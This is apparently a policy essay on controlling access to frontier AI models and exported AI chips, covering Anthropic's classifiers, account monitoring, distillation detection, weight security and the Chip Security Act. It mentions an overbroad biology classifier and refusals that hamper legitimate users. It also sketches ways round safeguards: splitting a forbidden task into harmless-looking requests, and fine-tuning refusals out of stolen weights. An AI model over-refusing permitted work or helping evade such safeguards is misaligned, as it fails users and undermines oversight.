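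Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends starting with a very broad biology classifier and narrowing it later, because the alternative was to delay the whole model. That choice disadvantaged biologists. Anthropic also apologised, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, for having used some safeguards that users could not see. Visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, but users who encounter hidden ones may not know why the model is giving worse answers.

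After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. A government that had already accepted such a scale might have asked for a fix before ordering a withdrawal.

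### Checking accounts

Developers also decide who may open an account. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and since September 2025 it has refused companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by companies based in China or another unsupported region. Its classifiers and verification programmes therefore add to its own blanket restriction, and a Chinese hospital cannot get Fable by agreeing to stricter monitoring.

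A developer can block a region by looking up each user's internet address, and can ask for a telephone number, payment card or company records. False locations and shell companies can defeat these checks, as they can defeat checks on chips and cloud computing. Resellers make the problem worse because one approved account may serve hundreds of people the developer has not checked.

Monitoring an account over time can reveal misuse that checks on single requests miss. An attacker may split a forbidden task into twenty harmless-looking questions, each of which passes the classifier. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days, partly to find misuse spread over many requests. It says it will not train new models on this data, but the policy is still a problem for a bank or hospital that does not want its questions stored.

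### Detecting attempts to copy a model

A competitor can use distillation to give its own model some of a hosted model's abilities without having the weights. It sends the hosted model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had copied capabilities from its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, an average of about 670 per account, which an ordinary programmer could reach in a few weeks. Anthropic therefore had to look for connections between accounts, such as similar questions, shared payment details and coordinated timing. One reseller network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests.

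The figures come from a company that competes with the laboratories it accused, and they cover only the campaigns it found. They do not measure how much the laboratories gained. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, 16 million answers would total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the text used to train DeepSeek-V3. Distillation on that scale could not replace the original training, but carefully chosen answers could teach an existing model to write code or solve problems in steps.

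Anthropic can respond to suspected copying without closing the account. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes certain requests connected with distillation to a less capable model. Someone trying to copy Fable 5 then has only the weaker model's answers to train on, but an honest researcher whom the classifier has misjudged also gets those weaker answers.

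### When the weights leave the server

All these tools depend on the developer running the model. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model without an account. The classifiers are separate programs on the developer's servers, so they do not come with the file. The refusals trained into the model do come with it, but whoever has the file can remove them cheaply by fine-tuning. The developer also has no log of how the model is used, and there is no way to recall the copies.

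A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The separation between Fable and Mythos therefore depends on the security of the servers, because the two products share one underlying model and someone who stole Fable's weights would also have most of what Anthropic withholds from Fable's users.

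Some developers publish their weights so that others can run and adapt the model. The law offers little help once the weights are public. US export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious chokepoint for large-scale use, but not for small users. A one-terabyte model needs the memory of about 13 H100s, so two ordinary AI servers can run it. Serving millions of people would take thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide.

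### Open-weight models from China

The best open-weight models now come from Chinese laboratories and are some months behind the leading American ones. Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, matched what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable, which supported Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak was minor. But because Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, the match also showed that neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department could keep that ability away from anyone.

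The test that Goodman and colleagues devised for supercomputers also applies to AI models. A restriction works only on abilities above $L$, the level that people can reach regardless of the rules. For AI models, $L$ is roughly what the best downloadable model can do. Below that level, neither a classifier on Fable nor an export order against it can keep an ability from a determined attacker, and both inconvenience honest users. RANE warns that American limits could also help Chinese rivals sell their own models abroad. A programmer in Jakarta who loses access to Fable overnight, or finds that it keeps refusing to debug her code, can switch to a downloaded model, which American officials cannot withdraw.

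Above $L$, either approach can give defenders time, perhaps months. This helps if they use it well, which is the reasoning behind giving Mythos to the organisations that protect networks before similar abilities become freely available. A broad export order works against this because it also takes the model away from foreign defenders. The June order left Moonshot's customers unaffected but deprived allied countries of a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

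Chip controls and detecting copying may both slow the rise of $L$, because Moonshot has used Nvidia chips abroad and, according to Anthropic, has also used distillation. A developer's checks on its customers will therefore restrict access to an ability for longer if other laboratories cannot easily train a model with the same ability.

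## The Chip Security Act and proposals to trade verification for looser controls

Anthropic got its models back on the market partly by accepting conditions, and the US government could offer chip sellers a similar exchange. Sellers would show where their chips are, and the government would let them sell to more countries with fewer licences. The Chip Security Act, which Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, had this exchange as one of its stated aims. Later drafts kept the duty to verify where chips are but dropped most of what exporters might have received in return. Congress is now close to passing a version in the annual defence bill.

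### From location checks to a menu

The original U.S. House version of the *Chip Security Act* would have given the commerce secretary 180 days to ensure exported AI chips came "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification". Licence holders would also have had to "promptly report" credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

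The bill began with detection, but the secretary would then have spent up to a year studying further tools, some of which might have prevented unauthorised use. These included "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, which could have led to a remote shut-off. If a tool proved suitable, the secretary would have had to require it within two more years.

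A draft dated 15 July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the 180 days to a year and offered a menu of methods:

- on-site audits or stock counts at the approved destination
- regular certifications by an American-headquartered company that it still controls all its chips
- pings to a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the secretary believes can locate a chip "with significant confidence"

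In an August 2025 amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) called for a mechanism that "permits location verification", which a chip could arguably have even if nobody ever checked where it was. Under this draft, an American cloud company with servers in Johor might have certified its own chips without pinging any of them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which required "reliable verification", "to the maximum extent practicable", of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. The text no longer required proof of the chip's location as such.

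On 28 June, Huizenga filed a version for the 2027 defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would require exported AI chips to have "a chip security mechanism that enables reliable verification" of whether they have gone to such a destination. But the requirement would now apply only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that the commerce secretary sends to Congress, so the secretary, who has to impose the requirement, would also help decide how far it goes.

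| | May 2025 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must show | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional for the commerce secretary to require |
| Shut-off functions | A study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips | No duty to require them | No duty to require them |
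| Looser controls | A stated aim, with recommendations after two years | The same, plus possible faster licensing | Recommendations after 210 days |

### What the June text would require

A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the secretary adds. A server moved from Johor to Shenzhen would be in a destination of concern, but one that a Chinese company rented in Johor would not. The May 2025 bill would, however, have made a licence holder report a change of user.

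The June text also changed the reporting duty. The earlier bill required exporters to report evidence of diversion. Under the June text, the final rule "may include a reporting requirement" for cases in which the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. An exporter might therefore have to file a report without any evidence of diversion, merely because the mechanism had not confirmed that the chip was still in a permitted place.

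That would catch a chip that went straight from a warehouse to China and never replied to a ping, but it could also catch thousands of chips that were just idle or behind a firewall. The text requires the secretary to allow a "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism, and the length of that period would largely determine how many reports BIS received about honest owners.

The June text allows, but does not require, the secretary to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported AI chip. The secretary could make anyone in the supply chain provide the information. CSET recommended that a single organisation hold such a record.

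The text states that nothing in it directs the secretary to require mechanisms that may "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Nvidia could still add a shut-off voluntarily, and the secretary's powers under other laws remain intact, so the clause is not a ban. But it gives no support to chip licensing, since a chip that stops when its permit expires has a kind of kill switch. Another clause says that the secretary need not require physical changes to hardware for location checks, so these checks would rely on detection tools that work with existing chips.

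If the president signed the text into law on 31 December 2026, the secretary's first recommendations would be due on 29 July 2027, draft rules by 27 September and the final rule by the end of that year. Rehman, who reports having no legal experience, considers these deadlines far too long. Rehman also objects that the options include "periodic" rather than random audits, which would give a cheat time to prepare, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

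The secretary could also waive the requirements, but only after finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that existing powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

### Progress in the defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so supporters of smaller measures often try to attach them to it. The House passed its version for 2027 by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Supporters wanted the final version to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment.

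American Compass and two other conservative groups wrote to House leaders in August to ask for all three bills. Semafor reported that the White House opposed them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, agreed on 3 December to include them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The House version of that text is the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature at that point.

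Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the negotiated bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. A former White House official told them that the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. He said negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, and they may have changed the June wording on chip security too.

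### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The public evidence consists mainly of a prototype on the H100 and studies of ordinary computers, so "untested" is fair for a system covering every exported AI chip. "Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend, because the May 2025 bill and the June text limit the secretary to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law, and the June text also accepts audits.

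Nvidia may have been less doubtful in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who helped promote the bill, said the company had told him the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. Newsroom America attributes this account to a November 2026 report in MIT Technology Review. It is one supporter's version of a private conversation, so it carries limited weight by itself. Nvidia later required foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence to verify where their chips are, which is better evidence.

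How much the system would achieve depends on enforcement as well as technical feasibility. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that location verification would fill an enforcement gap because BIS cannot keep up with smuggling at its present scale. But BIS would still need inspectors to follow up the leads it produced, as CSET recommended, and a tracking requirement would not provide them.

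Some industry groups worried that the bill would hamper American exports, but a group of companies rejected that claim in a letter supporting the bill, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. A tracking requirement could deter buyers who dislike monitoring, but it could also allow sales in countries where officials would otherwise refuse a licence. The net effect on sales depends on whether tracking leads officials to grant those licences.

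### China's back-door complaint

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China. A back door is a hidden way into a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and American experts' claims that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no technical proof that the H20 had either function.

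Nvidia denied the allegation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued the following week that building back doors or kill switches into chips would help hackers and hostile governments. A flaw in a shared mechanism could expose every chip that used it, including those in American hospitals and banks.

Reber's argument is strongest against a remote shut-off, because an attacker who took control of one could disable working machines. A ping gives an attacker much less, since the chip only signs a random number and returns it. But a new service that accepts outside messages can contain mistakes. Under the July 2025 draft, the secretary did not have to require anything that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. By June 2026 the wording was "meaningfully undermine", which seems to tolerate a small added risk.

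The July draft already contained the clause on kill switches two weeks before the summons. A clause in an unfinished American bill was unlikely to reassure Chinese officials. They also had a commercial reason to distrust Nvidia, because they wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. In the weeks after the summons, the authorities discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

Beijing has since widened its objections. When American lawmakers moved to put the three chip bills into the defence bill, it denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

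Losing the trust of Chinese buyers matters little for chips that they are not allowed to buy anyway. The greater risk is that data-centre operators in Malaysia or the Gulf also come to distrust the chips. They can check published monitoring software and refuse remote shut-offs in their contracts, but they cannot easily check every layer of a chip designed abroad. SpaceX's limits on Ukrainian drones give them a practical reason to worry about functions that a foreign supplier controls.

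### Certified chips for more countries

CNAS suggested in 2024 that the US government encourage chip companies to develop on-chip security by promising to allow more exports of chips that had it. Without that promise, a company has little commercial reason to pay for features whose main effect is to restrict its customers.

Such a scheme could begin with a published security standard. An independent laboratory would try to defeat a chip's location check and certify the design if the attempts failed. Exporters could then send chips of that design to approved data centres in listed countries without applying for a licence each time. If chips stopped responding to location checks and the data centre's operator could not explain why, BIS would restore the licence requirement for that buyer.

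Supporters of the Chip Security Act have similarly argued that verification would let companies sell sensitive chips to Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that buyers would send them on to China. Vietnam is another candidate, but verification would have to loosen an older restriction there, because BIS imposed a licence requirement for advanced AI chips on Vietnam in 2023, three years before it did so for Malaysia.

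A lower rate of diversion would not necessarily mean fewer diverted chips. Let $N_0$ be the number of chips sold to a country under strict licensing and $r_0$ the share that smugglers divert. If looser rules raise sales to $N_1$, the number of diverted chips falls only if the new share $r_1$ satisfies

$$r_1 < r_0\frac{N_0}{N_1}$$

Suppose strict licensing allows 20,000 chips a year and smugglers divert 10% of them, or 2,000. With verification and looser licensing, sales rise to 100,000. The number of diverted chips would then fall only if smugglers took less than 2%. At 3%, they would take 3,000 chips, but honest users would get 97,000 instead of 18,000. A government worried only about China's total computing power would reject that trade-off, while one that also valued exports and alliances might accept it.

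If every exported chip must have a location check, a seller can no longer offer one in return for easier licensing. But a compulsory system would give BIS location records from many countries, and good records from Malaysia, for example, could later justify relaxing the controls there.

### Three earlier bargains

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a version of this exchange. It left 18 close allies largely free to buy advanced chips and kept strict limits on countries under arms embargoes. Most other countries got a quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, which they could double by signing an agreement with the United States. A company that met security and reporting standards could apply for approval to exceed the quota. By the end of 2027, an approved company from a quota country could have received the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in one country.

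The Diffusion Rule therefore rewarded verification, but it first imposed new limits on countries such as Malaysia, where most buyers had not needed a licence. BIS announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, so no one can tell from the rule whether approved data centres would have kept their chips out of China. The rule's formal withdrawal in November 2026 also restored earlier licence requirements for some groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster.

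The Data Center Validated End User programme, introduced in autumn 2024, directly exchanges verification for easier supply. A data centre gets advance approval by giving BIS information about its owners, customers and security, and by accepting inspections. The programme relies on records and visits rather than pings. It suits large operators better, because a small data centre may be unable to afford the security and paperwork.

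Officials can make similar bargains in individual licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, from Abu Dhabi, and Humain, from Saudi Arabia, each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. Meeting the same requirements would not entitle other Gulf companies to the same terms.

The permission to sell H200 chips to China loosened a control on the most sensitive destination. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell them to approved customers there, with 25% going to the US government. The following month, a BIS rule moved such chips to case-by-case review. The rule also capped volumes, required checks on remote users, and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips' performance before export.

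The laboratory test shows that a chip is no more powerful than the rule allows, but not who uses it after delivery. A location check would not help much, because an H200 in Shenzhen may be where its licence allows. The important question is whether a commercial customer shares the chip with the armed forces, and the rule leaves much of that checking to the seller and buyer. The US government accepted a payment, a cap and promises about customers without requiring continuous verification. Faisal reports that the H200, one generation behind the Blackwell chips that the defence bill would ban, remains available case by case.

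### What the current texts offer in return

The May 2025 bill included a statement of Congress's view that detecting smuggling might allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. The statement gave exporters no rights. The July draft went slightly further and suggested faster licensing for chips with enhanced security mechanisms.

The June 2026 text contains neither passage. It requires the secretary to develop incentives for companies to adopt the mechanisms, but does not specify any. It also calls for "any recommendations" on giving exporters more flexibility over destinations for chips that have the mechanisms. The secretary could choose to make none, and BIS would not have to act on any that were made. The text lets the secretary vary the mechanism by region or company, so a trusted buyer might face a lighter check, but this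 would not reduce the need for a licence.

Shepardson and Freifeld report that the negotiated bill includes a tracking requirement, a Blackwell ban and a licence requirement for remote access. They mention no loosening of controls in return, although a short news report on a bill of more than 4,000 pages could omit one.

The November 2026 rule excuses some exporters from a licence in return for reports, but only if the buyer is American-owned. A Malaysian-owned data centre cannot get the same treatment, even if it accepts daily pings, random audits and a public record of its customers.

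BIS could change that without waiting for Congress by extending the exemption to any data centre in the five countries that passes specified checks. It could start with a few companies and a limited number of chips, compare the results with those of licensed data centres, and withdraw the exemption from any company that failed. The approved-data-centre programme provides much of the legal model, and Nvidia's monitoring service could supply some of the evidence.
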